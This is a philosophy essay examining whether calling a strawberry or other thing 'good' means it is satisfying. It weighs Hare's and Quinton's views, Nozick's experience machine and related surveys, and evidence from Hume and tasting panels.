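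Hare replied in 1970 that statements are in the same position as commendations. Someone who says "If the cat is on the mat, it is purring" does not state that the cat is on the mat. We can still explain what "The cat is on the mat" means by saying what people use it to state. We understand the longer sentence because we know what we could conclude if the cat were there. Similarly, we understand "If these are good, buy them" because we know what to conclude once we are ready to commend the strawberries.

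Ring points out that Searle needed a similar explanation himself. Saying "I promise" makes a promise, but saying "If he promises to come, we'll wait" does not. Searle explained this by saying that the second speaker is supposing that the man performs the act of promising. Ring answers that someone who says "If the cake is good" could likewise be supposing the act that people perform when they say "That is good".

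The comparison with promising is imperfect, because a promise exists only if someone makes it, whereas a strawberry can be good even if nobody ever commends it. A shopper who wonders whether the strawberries are good is not wondering whether anyone has praised them. Ring has a better idea, which is that commendations can be true or false. Philosophers of Hare's generation had modelled commending on promising, and "I promise" is neither true nor false. But describing is an act too, and someone who describes a lemon as yellow says something true. So Ring thinks that calling a strawberry good can both commend it, as part of what "good" means, and be correct or incorrect. The shopper can then suppose that it is correct. This solves the problem about "if" but leaves open what makes the remark correct, and Quinton can answer that it is the strawberry's capacity to give satisfaction.

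Hurka (1982), in *The Speech Act Fallacy Fallacy*, defends Hare with an account of what it is to accept a remark. On his account, a speaker tries to produce a response in the hearer by getting her to recognise a reason for it. The response is a belief if he is asserting something and an action if he is prescribing something. The hearer accepts the remark when she gives that response for the reason he intended. This explains why accepting a commendation involves doing something.

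Hurka also suggests that a customer can accept "If you want sweet strawberries, buy these" either by buying them or by ceasing to want sweet strawberries. He thinks that giving up a desire can also be a way of accepting a value judgement outside morality. So a customer who hears that the strawberries are good and decides that he does not want strawberries after all has not rejected what the greengrocer said. This is more believable than the view that he can accept a commendation only by choosing the thing commended.

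Hurka got the idea for this defence from an unpublished paper by Lloyd Humberstone, which does not contain it but defends a form of naturalism in a similar way. Even if Hurka's defence succeeds, then, it shows only that commending could be part of the meaning of "good". Hare still needs the strawberry argument to show that it is.

### Naturalism without synonyms

The survey *Twentieth Century Moral Philosophy* mentions naturalists from John Dewey and R. B. Perry early in the century to the Cornell realists and Frank Jackson at its end, and notes that they did not always offer definitions. The Cornell realists, for instance, thought we could investigate goodness without being able to define the word, much as chemists investigated water and found that it was H2O. Such an investigation might find that goodness is the capacity to satisfy, even if that is not what the word means.

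Hare's argument cannot exclude this possibility, because it is only about meaning. If "water" meant "H2O", "Water is H2O" would tell us only that H2O is H2O, but that is no objection to chemistry. The comparison saves Quinton's 1988 remark that satisfaction is the ultimate basis of all value, but not his 1973 remark about good cars, which explained what we assert when we judge something good. A medieval cook who judged that her pot was full of water was not asserting anything about hydrogen. Similarly, if goodness is the capacity to satisfy only in the way that water is H2O, someone who calls a strawberry good need not be asserting anything about satisfaction, and Quinton was wrong about what such judgements assert.

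He would also need a different kind of evidence. Chemists identified water with H2O because this explained how water behaves. A naturalist who identifies goodness with the capacity to satisfy would have to show that this explains what we know about good things, such as why we look for different features in strawberries and cars, and why our criteria change when our tastes do. The fact that people prize sweetness because they enjoy it supports this identity better than it supports a claim about what "good" means.

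Another possibility is that value judgements follow from facts without having the same meaning, just as "He is a bachelor" entails "He is male". Cottingham, in *Neo-Naturalism and its Pitfalls*, calls the derivation of values from facts a fallacy that persists despite all attempts to eliminate it. But Hare's own test of entailment makes the derivation harder to dismiss. By this test, one sentence entails another if accepting the first and rejecting the second is enough to show that a person has misunderstood one of them. Foster argues that "This strawberry is sweet, juicy, firm, red, large and ripe" therefore entails "This is a good strawberry". That is hard to believe, since a cook who thinks small strawberries are better has not misunderstood either sentence.

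Foster's argument is more convincing when applied to satisfaction. Suppose someone agrees that a strawberry would satisfy everyone who wanted one, better than any other strawberry and with no ill effects, and then denies that it is a good strawberry. We would probably ask him what he meant by "good". Even the monk does not deny that the strawberries he left were good. Hare could reply that the facts imply only that the strawberry is "good" in inverted commas, but he would then have to say the same about a great many ordinary remarks.

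Foster also suggests that a naturalist could replace the vague word "good" with a more exact concept that serves most of the same purposes. Rudolf Carnap called this explication. Scientists have explicated "warmer than", for example, by measuring temperature. Carnap required the new concept to be similar to the old one, exact, fruitful and simple. Hare objected that a philosopher who defines "good" as he pleases is no longer studying the word that people use. Foster replies that explications are not arbitrary, because the new concept has to fit most of the cases in which people used the old one. Satisfaction fits the use of "good" for strawberries well, but it is not very exact if Quinton is right that we can compare pleasures only impressionistically.

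Quinton was not proposing a replacement for "good". He was closer to George Hourani, who knew Hare's work and defended a similar view four years after *The Language of Morals*. According to a review in The Spectator (1956), Hourani thought ethics was a study of how ordinary English speakers use the main moral words. He took "good" to mean roughly "satisfaction evenly distributed", and he thought that calling a painting beautiful meant predicting that it would cause much satisfaction in the long run.

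Quinton, too, was looking for the meaning people already give to "good". He thought philosophers could prove a first principle by showing that it was an implicit definition. They could do this by showing that denying it eventually led to an obvious contradiction, or by testing rival principles on particular cases. He did not expect the contradiction to be obvious from the start, because then nobody would have questioned the principle.

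### Beliefs about what we would want

In 1989 Michael Smith, David Lewis and Mark Johnston discussed theories that explain value by how we are disposed to respond to things. These theories are more careful relatives of Quinton's account. Smith begins with three claims about moral judgements that all seem true:

- A moral judgement expresses a belief.
- Someone who judges an act right necessarily has some motive to do it, though other motives may be stronger.
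- Having a motive involves having a desire.

If moral judgements express beliefs and are necessarily connected with motives, then certain beliefs must bring desires with them. But it seems possible to have any belief without any particular desire. Hare's solution was to deny that moral judgements express beliefs. Foot at one time denied the necessary connection with motives. She thought that a good upbringing gives people both moral beliefs and a desire to act on them, but that a person could have the beliefs without the desire. The greengrocer's "You'll enjoy these" works in the way Foot describes, because the customer believes him and also happens to want to enjoy her fruit.

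A dispositional theorist can accept all three claims. On such a theory, to judge an act right is to believe that we would want to do it in suitable conditions. Since the belief is about our own desires, it is less surprising that people who have it usually have the desire too.

Smith first defends the connection with motives by arguing that we deliberate about which option is desirable in order to choose one. If a person could coherently think, "Yes, this is desirable, but so what?", it is hard to see what further thought would get him to act. Smith allows that tired or despairing people may see all the good they could do but lack the will to do it. So he concludes only that a person who judges an option desirable either has a motive to choose it or is irrational. This connection is looser than Hare's, who thought that someone who sincerely accepts a command will carry it out if he can.

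Smith then considers a challenge based on Foot's comparison of morality with etiquette. Etiquette requires us to reply in the third person to a letter written in the third person. The rule applies even to people who do not care about etiquette. They recognise the rule without embracing it, and nobody calls them irrational if they reply in the first person.

"This is a good strawberry" seems more like a remark about etiquette than like "This is the desirable option". A man who dislikes strawberries can pick out the good ones for a friend without wanting to eat them. Hare can reply that the man is not choosing a strawberry for himself. But if the judgement guides only people who want a strawberry, it starts to resemble "If you want a strawberry, choose this one", and Hare admits that an imperative of this kind can follow from facts. Strawberries may therefore have been a poor example for his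 purposes. The claim that judgements guide choice by their meaning is more plausible when we are deciding what to do, all things considered, than when we are judging fruit.

Lewis wrote about value in general. He defined values as what we would value in ideal conditions, so he had to explain what valuing is, what sorts of thing can be values, which conditions are ideal and who "we" are. He took valuing to be desiring to desire, and he thought conditions were ideal when we imagined the thing as fully as possible.

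The monk shows how Lewis differs from Quinton. He knows exactly what sweet strawberries taste like, and he does not want to want one. If everyone were like him, eating sweet strawberries would not be a value on Lewis's definition, but the strawberries would still satisfy people and so would be good on Quinton's. Lewis can therefore agree with Hare that a person may know what would satisfy him and not value it, while still treating value judgements as beliefs. But Quinton can explain more easily why the monk calls the strawberries good even though he left them.

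Lewis's definition does not guarantee that people who judge something to be a value will want it. I may believe that I would value an experience if I could imagine it fully, but feel no interest in it because I cannot imagine it now. Smith had reservations about how Lewis's theory connects value to motives. Johnston held that something is a value if practical reason supports valuing it. Hare would have asked whether a claim about what reason supports is still purely descriptive.

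Smith also notes that a dispositional theory can be right about what value judgements mean even if, as Mackie thought, all of them are false. They could all be false if people's desires would not agree even in the right conditions. This is less likely with judgements about strawberries, since we can always say that strawberries are good for people who like them sweet.

### What each side has to give up

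Quinton cannot keep all three of these claims:

- "Satisfying" is a purely factual word, so a tasting panel could find out whether a strawberry is satisfying without making a value judgement.
- To call a strawberry good is to say that it is satisfying.
- Anyone who accepts that a strawberry is good must see that as a reason to choose it, whatever else he wants.

The stricter ascetic accepts what the panel tells him and sees no reason to choose the strawberry. Quinton's least damaging reply would be to give up the claim that everyone who accepts that a strawberry is good must see a reason to choose it. He could then say that calling a strawberry good commends it to people who want what strawberries can give them, and that an ascetic who agrees that it is good but doesn't care has not misunderstood the judgement. He could still argue that satisfaction gives everyone a reason, but not that this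 follows from the meaning of "good".

If Quinton preferred to keep the link with reasons, he could give up his claim about what we mean when we call a strawberry good, and offer satisfaction only as the standard for judging strawberries. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart did something similar in ethics. He agreed with Hare that the basic principle of morality is neither true nor false, adopted the general happiness as his own fundamental choice, and expected any benevolent person to do the same. Quinton thought this evaded the real issue, which is whether benevolence is the whole of virtue. Smart's approach would also leave Quinton without an account of what value judgements mean.

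Hare has to give up the premise that two sentences have the same meaning only if we can do the same things with both, because it would rule out the correct definition of "rectangular". Without that premise, the fact that people commend strawberries by calling them good does not show that commending is part of what "good" means. He could limit his conclusion to remarks that entail a command, since no purely factual definition would fit those. But he would then have to show that people who say "This is a good strawberry" are usually making such a remark. The examples of the monk, the ascetic and the man choosing fruit for a friend suggest that speakers often are not.

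## Getting what one wants and feeling satisfied

Even if "satisfying" is a purely factual word, Quinton has to say which fact it states. According to Glover, *The Nature of Things* distinguishes morality from other values by its content, not by any formal test, and Quinton argues that this content is broadly utilitarian. Glover thinks Quinton reaches this conclusion too briskly from the supposed tautology that all desires are for satisfaction, but does not explain why. The most likely problem is that "All desires are for satisfaction" can mean two things and Quinton's argument depends on both meanings, though this is a reconstruction of Glover's objection.

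### Two senses of "satisfaction"

If a woman wants a strawberry and gets one, her desire is fulfilled. Fulfilment means only that what she wanted has come about, whether or not anybody feels anything. Felt satisfaction is the experience of being pleased or contented, which she may or may not have when she eats the strawberry.

If "satisfaction" means fulfilment, it is a tautology that all desires are for satisfaction, because people who want something want it to come about. But this does not give people a common aim. Two children who want the last strawberry both want fulfilment only in the sense that two football teams both want to win, since each wants a different outcome. It also does not follow that happiness matters, since a person may want revenge or a plain headstone.

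If "satisfaction" means felt satisfaction, the claim is that whatever people seem to want, they really want a feeling. Philosophers call this psychological hedonism. It would help a utilitarian, because everyone would then be pursuing the same kind of thing. But it is a claim about human motives, and it may well be false, since a man who leaves his money to a hospital in his will does not expect to enjoy the new ward.

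So the argument is certain only if "satisfaction" means fulfilment, but a utilitarian needs it to mean a feeling. Quinton had raised this problem himself about Mill's claim that people desire nothing but pleasure.

A person can get what she wants without feeling satisfied, as when a parent wants her children to do well and they do so after her death. People seem unsure whether this is good for her. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, mentions asking people whether an event can make their lives better or worse if they never experience its effects. Those without philosophical training answer confidently, but often contradict themselves when he asks about being insulted behind their backs.

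Fulfilling a desire can also disappoint. A man who has always wanted a strawberry farm may buy one and find that he hates it. Crisp (2003), in *Hedonism Reconsidered*, reports L. W. Sumner's explanation that we desire things we expect to enjoy in the future, but getting them cannot guarantee that we will enjoy them. Quinton relied on cases like this to show that people can be wrong about the value of what they want, so he cannot have thought that fulfilling a desire is enough to make a thing valuable.

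People can also feel satisfaction without having wanted anything beforehand. A cyclist thinking about her work passes a field of ripe strawberries and enjoys the smell. If only the fulfilment of earlier desires had value, the smell would have no value for her unless we assumed she had a standing wish for pleasant surprises.

### Butler on hunger

Joseph Butler, from whom Quinton took the idea that prudence is second-order, also gave the classic argument against psychological hedonism. In sermons published in 1726, Butler argued that hunger is a desire for food, not for the pleasure of eating. Food pleases a hungry man because he has an appetite for it. He would get no pleasure from swallowing a stone, because he has no appetite for stones. The pleasure therefore depends on a desire for the food itself, so that desire cannot be a desire for the pleasure.

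The cyclist is a counterexample if Butler meant that every pleasure depends on an earlier desire. If she rides past the field again tomorrow just to enjoy the smell, she also wants a pleasure. But Butler does not need to show that nobody ever wants pleasure, because psychological hedonism is a claim about all desires. Hunger alone refutes it if he has described hunger correctly.

A hedonist might reply that pleasure explains our desires even when it is not what we desire. We may want food for itself only because eating has pleased us in the past. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* attributes a view of this kind to Silverstein, who holds that pleasure determines how all our desires form. This theory concerns the causes of desire and would need evidence from psychology, so it cannot defend the supposed tautology.

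Quinton can accept Butler's argument and keep the satisfaction account. His image of expected pleasure as a shadow cast by desire suggests that the pleasure is not what the desire is for. To explain why strawberries are valuable, he needs to claim only that they satisfy people, not that people eat them in order to feel satisfied. But he loses a quick argument from human desires to utilitarianism.

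### The experience machine

The best-known objection to explaining value by felt satisfaction comes from Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). Nozick imagined a machine that could stimulate your brain to give you any experience you wanted. You would think and feel that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, but you would be floating in a tank with electrodes attached to your head. He asked whether you should plug in for life. In a version he published in 1989, friendly beings from another galaxy provide machines for everyone who wants one, and you forget that you ever plugged in.

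Nozick expected most people to refuse. He thought they would do so because they want to do certain things, to be a certain kind of person, and to be in contact with a reality that people have not made. Applied to Quinton, the argument is:

1. If felt satisfaction is the basis of all value, then a life in the machine is better for the person who lives it than a real life that feels less satisfying.
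2. Most people judge that it is not better.
3. The best explanation of their judgement is that something matters to a person's life besides how it feels.
4. So felt satisfaction is not the basis of all value.

The third step is needed because, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, reality is not proved valuable just because most people value it. If people refuse the machine out of habit or distrust of machinery, their refusal is not evidence about what makes a life good.

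Nozick's example threatens Quinton's account of what is good for a person, and his remark that enjoyment or satisfaction is the ultimate basis of all value. It does not affect what Quinton said about cars or strawberries. A man in the tank may seem to taste a perfect strawberry, but there is no strawberry there for anyone to call good. The machine itself could be a good machine by Quinton's test, since it would satisfy people who wanted one.

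If "satisfaction" means fulfilment, the machine is a weaker objection, because a woman who wants to write a novel does not get what she wants by seeming to write one. But a few people want to plug in, and if a person's good is the fulfilment of their desires, the machine would be good for them. Anyone who thinks a life in the tank is a poor life for whoever lives it will reject that conclusion too.

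### What people choose

When Weijers put Nozick's 1974 scenario to 79 first-year students, 66 of them (84%) preferred reality. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of those who refused the machine had rejected some part of the story, for example by worrying that it would break down. Others cited responsibilities to other people, which Nozick had asked readers to set aside. Philosophers do not seem to be much better at following Nozick's instructions. In a 2018 study by Löhr, 46% of the philosophers who chose reality had misimagined the case in some way, compared with 39% of other people.

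Felipe De Brigard reversed the choice. The Chronicle of Higher Education reports that he asked undergraduates who had never studied philosophy to imagine learning that, because of a mistake, they had spent their whole lives so far in an experience machine. He then asked whether they would like to be unplugged. Only 24 students received each version of the story. When it included nothing about their real life, 54% wanted to return to it. The figure was 13% when they were really in a maximum-security prison and 50% when they were really multimillionaire artists living in Monaco.

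Most of the students should have left the machine whatever was waiting outside if they cared above all about reality, and nearly all of them should have gone to Monaco if they cared only about pleasure. De Brigard concluded that people prefer the life they have, whether or not it is real. Psychologists call an irrational preference for keeping things as they are status quo bias. Weijers (2013), in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, gives the example of students who randomly received either a mug or a chocolate bar for filling in a survey. About half of them should have wanted to swap, but only about 10% did. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that a dislike of risk may keep people out of the machine.

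Weijers then tried to write a version without the bias. In it, a stranger called Boris discovers that he has spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without noticing the switches, and that nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He has to choose one of them permanently. Weijers asked about 80 students what would be best for Boris, leaving aside the effects on anyone else, and about 55% said the machine.

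This is a difference of about 40 percentage points from the answers to Nozick's scenario. A later talk (Weijers 2018, *Experience Machine Experiments*) attributes 16 of those points to removing distractions from the story, 12 to making the choice on behalf of a stranger, and 12 to dividing Boris's past equally between the machine and reality. Only the last change deals purely with the status quo, though people may also be less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own. Status quo bias is probably real, but it explains less of the resistance to the machine than the overall difference suggests.

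Another problem with the story about Boris is that the machine offers him far more enjoyment than reality does, so someone could think that reality matters and still advise him to choose the machine. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, therefore made the two lives equally long and happy. Of 81 people he recruited online, 73 said that Boris should choose reality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this study as badly flawed because it did not let people answer that the two lives were equally good. But Rowland also asked people to explain their answers, and only one of the 73 said that the choice made no difference.

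Rowland's result shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much. Boris gives up nothing by choosing reality in this version, so even someone almost sure that only feelings matter has a reason to choose it, in case they are wrong. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer doubt such comparisons for a different reason: they suspect that we prefer the real life partly because it does some good to other people, which is a moral reason and not a fact about what is good for the person living it.

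The philosopher Basil Smith questioned whether De Brigard's students were biased. If you leave the machine, you lose the only family and friends you have ever known, and wanting to keep them is hardly irrational. Weijers (2019), in *There's No Place Like Home*, tested how much this matters. He offered 140 American adults a permanent place in a machine that would give them a much more enjoyable life among improved copies of their favourite people, and 42% thought they should accept for their own good. For another 101 people, he added that all their family and friends had already gone into machines of their own and would be out of reach either way, and 68% thought they should accept.

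The machine offers the same experiences in both versions, so the difference must come from what people would leave behind. Many people apparently want to be with their actual families and see less point in reality without them. A hedonist can reply that a world without friends or family would also be lonelier, and that people are avoiding the loneliness. We cannot tell from Weijers's numbers which explanation is right.

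In *Nozick's experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) found that only 29% of people were willing to use the machine, but 53% were willing to take a pill that would make their experiences more pleasant without changing what they perceived. So people seem to mind artificial pleasure less than losing touch with the world.

### Crisp's defence of felt satisfaction

The experiments make it harder to claim that nearly everyone rejects the machine, but they do not show that people care only about how their lives feel. Roger Crisp's defence of hedonism does not depend on how many people reject the machine. He grants that most of us recoil from it, and that the reaction may survive reflection, but denies that this refutes hedonism.

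Crisp holds that only enjoyable experiences are good for us, and that they are good only because we enjoy them. Like Quinton, he thinks that enjoyments share no single feeling. An experience is enjoyable if the person wants it, while she is having it, because of how it feels. To enjoy the smell of strawberries, the cyclist therefore need not have wanted it beforehand. She also need not want it to continue, since a scent that is delightful at first can be sickening after a minute.

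To test hedonism, Crisp compares three imaginary women. P writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, is brave and kind, and enjoys all of it. Q has been in an experience machine since birth and has experiences exactly like P's. R does everything that P does but takes no pleasure in any of it. Hedonism implies that Q's life is as good for her as P's is for P, which most people find hard to believe.

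Crisp replies that achievement, virtue and understanding usually bring enjoyment, and that people who aim directly at enjoyment often fail to find it. We may therefore do best to treat these things as valuable in themselves, much as a utilitarian may do best to keep promises without calculating the consequences each time. If we have learned to value them this way, we will naturally think that Q is missing something.

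Crisp also suggests that hunter-gatherers rewarded successful members of the group with food and esteem, which could explain why we prize achievement whether or not it is good for us. A critic can say the same about pleasure, since evolution presumably explains why we like sweet fruit. Crisp accepts that pleasure has an evolutionary history too, but thinks its value depends less on other people's opinions. Achievements also seem less important when we consider them with detachment. If everyone were as clever as Einstein, we might not think so much of doing physics at his level, but a pleasant afternoon would be just as pleasant if everyone else were having one too.

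Crisp's most persuasive example is R. It is hard to see what good her novel and her discoveries do her if she cares for none of them. But this shows at most that a good life must include enjoyment. We could still think, as Blanshard did, that enjoyment is necessary but not enough, and that P's life is better than Q's because P enjoys things that she has really done. Crisp himself claims only that hedonism is a reasonable view.

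Quinton has another possible answer to Nozick, though this too is a reconstruction. He thought of pleasure as a relation, and he defined a good car as one that would satisfy a person who wanted a car, which suggests that the person has to have the car as well as the feeling. P stands in this relation to her novel, but Q cannot because there is no novel. Quinton could therefore say that P takes satisfaction in her work and Q in an illusion. But he would still need to explain why satisfaction in a real novel is worth more than equal satisfaction in an imaginary one, and he could not do so by saying that real novels are better.

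### Satisfying because good

Nozick suspected that hedonists reverse the order of our desires. In a line that the Rotman Institute of Philosophy quotes, he says that we want the experience of doing things "only because we first want to do the actions". One can make a similar objection to explaining value by satisfaction. Suppose a grower is delighted to win first prize at a village show because she thinks her strawberries deserved it. If she learns that the judge drew the winner out of a hat, her delight will probably vanish. Her satisfaction seems to depend on her belief that the strawberries are good, so their goodness can hardly consist in their satisfying her. Ross made much the same objection to explaining goodness by admiration.

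Quinton could answer that the grower's belief is about satisfaction. She thinks that people who like strawberries would enjoy hers, and she is proud of having grown such fruit. Her pride depends on a value judgement, but the eaters' enjoyment does not, since nobody has to judge a strawberry good before enjoying its taste. The account is not circular as long as we can trace satisfactions like hers back to ones that do not depend on any value judgement.

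With books, it is harder to separate why someone enjoys a thing from what makes it good. Crisp imagines a woman who has just read *Pride and Prejudice* and would not exchange the experience for any amount of cold lemonade. She mentions its wit, beautiful sentences and characters. A hedonist, he says, can agree that these qualities explain why she enjoys the novel, and insist that only her enjoyment makes reading it good for her. This keeps the two explanations apart, but Crisp advises the hedonist to admit that the novel also has aesthetic value that does not depend on enjoyment. Quinton could not take this advice, because he thought aesthetic value was itself a matter of what people find satisfying to contemplate.

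In *Value, Interest, and Well-Being*, Macklem and Gardner (2006) argue more generally that value comes before satisfaction. They agree with the utilitarians that a thing is valuable only if it could contribute to human lives. But they deny that its value always lies in serving people's interests, or that serving people's interests always makes them better off.

Macklem and Gardner's main example is James Joyce, who wrote *Finnegans Wake*, a novel that very few people can follow. Was he wrong not to write a sequel to *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man* instead, which would have pleased many more readers? Uncertainty about how readers would respond does not justify his choice, because the sequel was always the safer one. Difficult books keep literature lively, but popular ones keep the public reading, so that does not justify it either. We could say that the interests of highbrow readers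 count for more, but Macklem and Gardner think that we would then be ranking interests by the worth of the things people are interested in, and so relying on a kind of value that does not come from serving interests.

Macklem and Gardner hold that a person has an interest in something only if it is valuable and she is capable of sharing in its value. It adds to her well-being only if it also advances her own goals. They imagine somebody making a beautiful set of golf clubs for the young Gauguin. The clubs would have been valuable regardless, but they would have been in his interests only if he had a talent for golf, and good for his well-being only if he had also made golf one of his goals. Macklem and Gardner think that people who equate well-being with the fulfilment of desires forget that goals matter because we use them to pursue things of value in a life too short to pursue them all.

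Quinton's best answer is that he explained value by a capacity to satisfy, which a thing can have even if few people ever benefit from it. Macklem and Gardner say that *Finnegans Wake* is valuable because it could in principle enrich readers who overcame their limitations. Quinton can say that it would satisfy readers who were able to follow it, just as a strawberry that nobody picks would satisfy someone who ate it. The example counts against measuring a book's value by adding up everyone's satisfaction, but not against Quinton's test for a good car, which does not depend on how many people want one.

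It is hard to say which readers count. Almost anything would satisfy some conceivable creature; there could be one that loved unripe strawberries, for example. Macklem and Gardner can appeal to readers without limitations such as illiteracy and philistinism. But a philistine is roughly someone who fails to see the value of art, so Quinton cannot use that word to explain what the value of art is.

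He could borrow a test from Mill, who thought that the better of two pleasures is the one that people prefer when they know both. Whether someone has read both kinds of novel, and which kind she prefers, are matters of fact. But Macklem and Gardner point out that people who learn to appreciate great books may come to enjoy merely good ones less. If so, the preference of a reader who knows both may be partly an effect of her education. This is less of a problem with strawberries, because people can usually taste two varieties on the same afternoon without losing their liking for either.

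## Whose satisfaction counts, and over how long

Two people who taste the same strawberries may like different ones. So when someone claims that a strawberry gives satisfaction, we need to know whom it satisfies, how long to count its effects, and how to combine different people's satisfaction. Quinton's test for a good car, that it would satisfy anyone who wanted a car, gives a clear answer only where tastes agree.

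### Two varieties of strawberry

Suppose a grower has room for only one variety of strawberry and asks ten people to taste two. Eight of them find the mild variety pleasant and get 3 units of satisfaction each, while the other two get none. Seven get nothing from the musky variety, but the other three love it and get 10 units each. Two of those three got nothing from the mild one, and these two are also the only experienced tasters in the group. With a second helping, the musky fruit is less novel and the three who love it get only 5 units each, while the mild fruit is as pleasant as before.

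| Rule | Mild | Musky | Better variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total satisfaction from one helping | 24 | 30 | Musky |
| Total satisfaction from two helpings | 48 | 45 | Mild |
| Satisfaction of the middle (median) eater, one helping | 3 | 0 | Mild |
| Number of people who enjoy it more than the other | 7 | 3 | Mild |
| Average for the experienced tasters, one helping | 0 | 10 | Musky |

The grower can know exactly what everyone feels and still not know which variety is better, because that depends on the rule. Small differences in what people feel can also change the result. If the seven people who were indifferent to the musky variety instead found it slightly unpleasant, at −1 unit each, its total for one helping would fall to 23, and the mild variety would win by that rule as well.

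Quinton could refuse to rank the two, and call each good only for the people who like it. The grower would still have to decide what to plant, but she could do that without deciding which strawberry is better. If she had room for both varieties and everyone took their favourite, the total for one helping would be 51 units, far more than either variety gives alone, so she would have reason to plant both.

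### What tasting panels measure

Plant scientists in Florida have run the kind of tasting panel a naturalist has in mind. Schwieterman, Colquhoun and colleagues (2014), in *Strawberry Flavor*, recruited 166 strawberry eaters over two winters and tested 54 samples from 35 varieties. About a hundred people came to each session, ate one or two whole berries of each sample, and rated their liking from −100 (the least pleasurable experience) to +100 (the most pleasurable).

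The best sample, from a variety called Festival, scored 36.6 on average, and the median for all the samples was 23.5. But in the first winter, Festival's score fell from 36.1 to 17.3 in five weeks, as the weather warmed and the fruit's sugar content fell by about half. The claim "Festival is a good strawberry" is therefore incomplete without a harvest date.

Fan, Hasing and colleagues (2021), in *Strawberry sweetness and consumer preference are enhanced by specific volatile compounds*, extended the work to seven years, 148 samples and 384 tasters. The average score was 25.8. When they tried to predict how much people would like a sample from its chemistry alone, sugars and acids accounted for about 30% of the variation in liking, and adding aroma compounds raised this to 55%. So average liking depends largely on what is in the fruit, as we would expect if strawberries have a real capacity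 to please people.

An average liking score is hard to treat as a judgment of the fruit, because it can hide disagreement among tasters. Schwieterman and colleagues found no relation between how sour a sample tasted and how much people liked it. Perhaps sourness mattered to nobody, but the average would look the same if half the panel loved sour fruit and half disliked it.

Strawberry eaters seem to agree quite well. *Strawberry Flavor* found that sweetness best predicted liking. In panels at Washington State University, 59% of tasters preferred strawberries that were more sweet than tart, and another 36% preferred them at least as sweet as tart, according to *Fruit and Soil Quality of Organic and Conventional Strawberry Agroecosystems*.

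Pomegranates divide people more sharply. *Pomegranate Quality from Consumers' Perspective* describes two tastings. In the first, the varieties' average scores all lay between 5.2 and 6.2, although individual scores for most varieties covered the whole scale. When the researchers grouped the 94 tasters by preference, a group of 66 rejected a variety called Acco, which the other 28 liked best. Judged by its average alone, Acco would seem a middling pomegranate. A shopkeeper may also be unable to guess which group a customer belongs to. *Resolving the Texture–Flavor Trade-Off in 'Annurca' Apples with an Integrated Postharvest System* found four groups of apple eaters, and neither age nor gender predicted which group a person was in.

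Average scores also depend on who tastes the fruit. Half the Florida tasters in the first study were 24 or younger, and older people might have scored it differently. Different people's scores may also not be comparable. The researchers tried to make them comparable by tying the ends of the scale to the best and worst experiences of any kind. But if one person's greatest pleasures are more intense than another's, a score of 40 will mean more satisfaction for the first person. A numerical scale therefore does not remove Quinton's doubts about measuring pleasures.

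Counting what people buy is an imperfect substitute for asking them how they feel, because people do not buy strawberries only for the taste. In *Analyzing Strawberry Preferences*, a survey of 496 buyers, appearance came first, followed by health benefits and then taste. A beautiful strawberry could therefore sell very well, at least for a while, even if it disappointed everyone.

### The experienced judge

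If ordinary people's tastes differ, perhaps we should trust the best tasters. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, in *Of the Standard of Taste*, first considers the opposite view, that nobody's feeling can be mistaken because a feeling doesn't represent anything outside itself. On this view, looking for real beauty is as pointless as looking for the real sweet or the real bitter. But Hume observes that we forget this principle and find a reader's taste absurd when he claims that John Ogilby, a minor poet, was as great as Milton.

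Hume's explanation is that some qualities naturally please human beings. If they fail to please someone, there is usually something wrong with the person or the circumstances. We would not ask a man with a fever to judge flavours, for example. Other people miss qualities that are present only in small amounts. In a story Hume takes from *Don Quixote*, two men taste wine from a large barrel. One says it is good apart from a slight taste of leather, and the other says it is good apart from a slight taste of iron. Everybody laughs at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather thong.

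Hume thinks a true judge has good sense and delicate taste, is practised, has compared many works, and is free from prejudice. The standard of taste is the joint verdict of such judges. He admits that they are rare and hard to identify, but insists that whether someone has these qualities is a question of fact. Quinton could therefore use the standard without giving up naturalism, though he would have to explain "good sense" and "prejudice" without relying on value judgements.

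The key proves that the two men could detect iron and leather, but not that anyone else would have enjoyed the wine more without those traces. Food scientists treat these as separate questions. *Volatiles Influencing Sensory Attributes and Bayesian Modeling of the Soluble Solids–Sweetness Relationship* explains that eight to twelve trained tasters are enough to describe a strawberry precisely, but their descriptions do not directly measure how much people like it. Measuring that requires a large panel of consumers.

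Wine tastings give some evidence about whether trained people like the same things as everyone else. In *Do More Expensive Wines Taste Better?*, Goldstein, Almenberg and colleagues (2008) analysed 6,175 ratings that 506 people gave to 523 wines priced from $1.65 to $150 a bottle. Neither the tasters nor the people pouring knew which wine was which. The tasters rated each wine "Bad", "Okay", "Good" or "Great", and the researchers treated these ratings as measures of the tasters' enjoyment, as Quinton presumably would have.

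About 12% of the tasters had some training in wine. For a wine that cost ten times as much as another, the researchers' model predicts a rating 4 points lower on a 100-point scale from untrained tasters and 7 points higher from trained ones. The second figure is less certain, since a relation that strong would appear by chance about one time in ten if price and rating were unrelated. Both effects are small compared with the variation among individual ratings, and the model explains less than 1% of that variation. Still, the trained and untrained tasters seem to have been looking for different things.

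Goldstein and colleagues ask whether the trained tasters had acquired their taste or had always had unusual palates, which may have led them to study wine. Quinton would need to know the answer, because the experts' verdict is evidence of what could satisfy the rest of us only if training would lead anyone to enjoy the expensive wines more; otherwise it is evidence only of what satisfies the experts.

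An acquired taste may not be worth acquiring. In the researchers' model, trained tasters rated wines under about $26 lower than untrained tasters did, and most of the wines in the study cost $15 or less. If the training caused this difference, it left people less satisfied with most of what they drank. Hume concedes that a very delicate palate can be a great inconvenience to a man and his friends, though he thinks a delicate taste in literature is always desirable.

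Mill's idea that the better pleasure is the one preferred by people who know both raises a similar question. The preferences of these competent judges may be evidence that one pleasure is better, or they may be what makes it better. Brännmark (2007), in *Pleasure, Preference, and Happiness*, distinguishes these two readings and favours one on which the preferences do both. Quinton needs them to be only evidence, because otherwise a strawberry that the judges disliked would be bad, however much satisfaction it gave everyone else.

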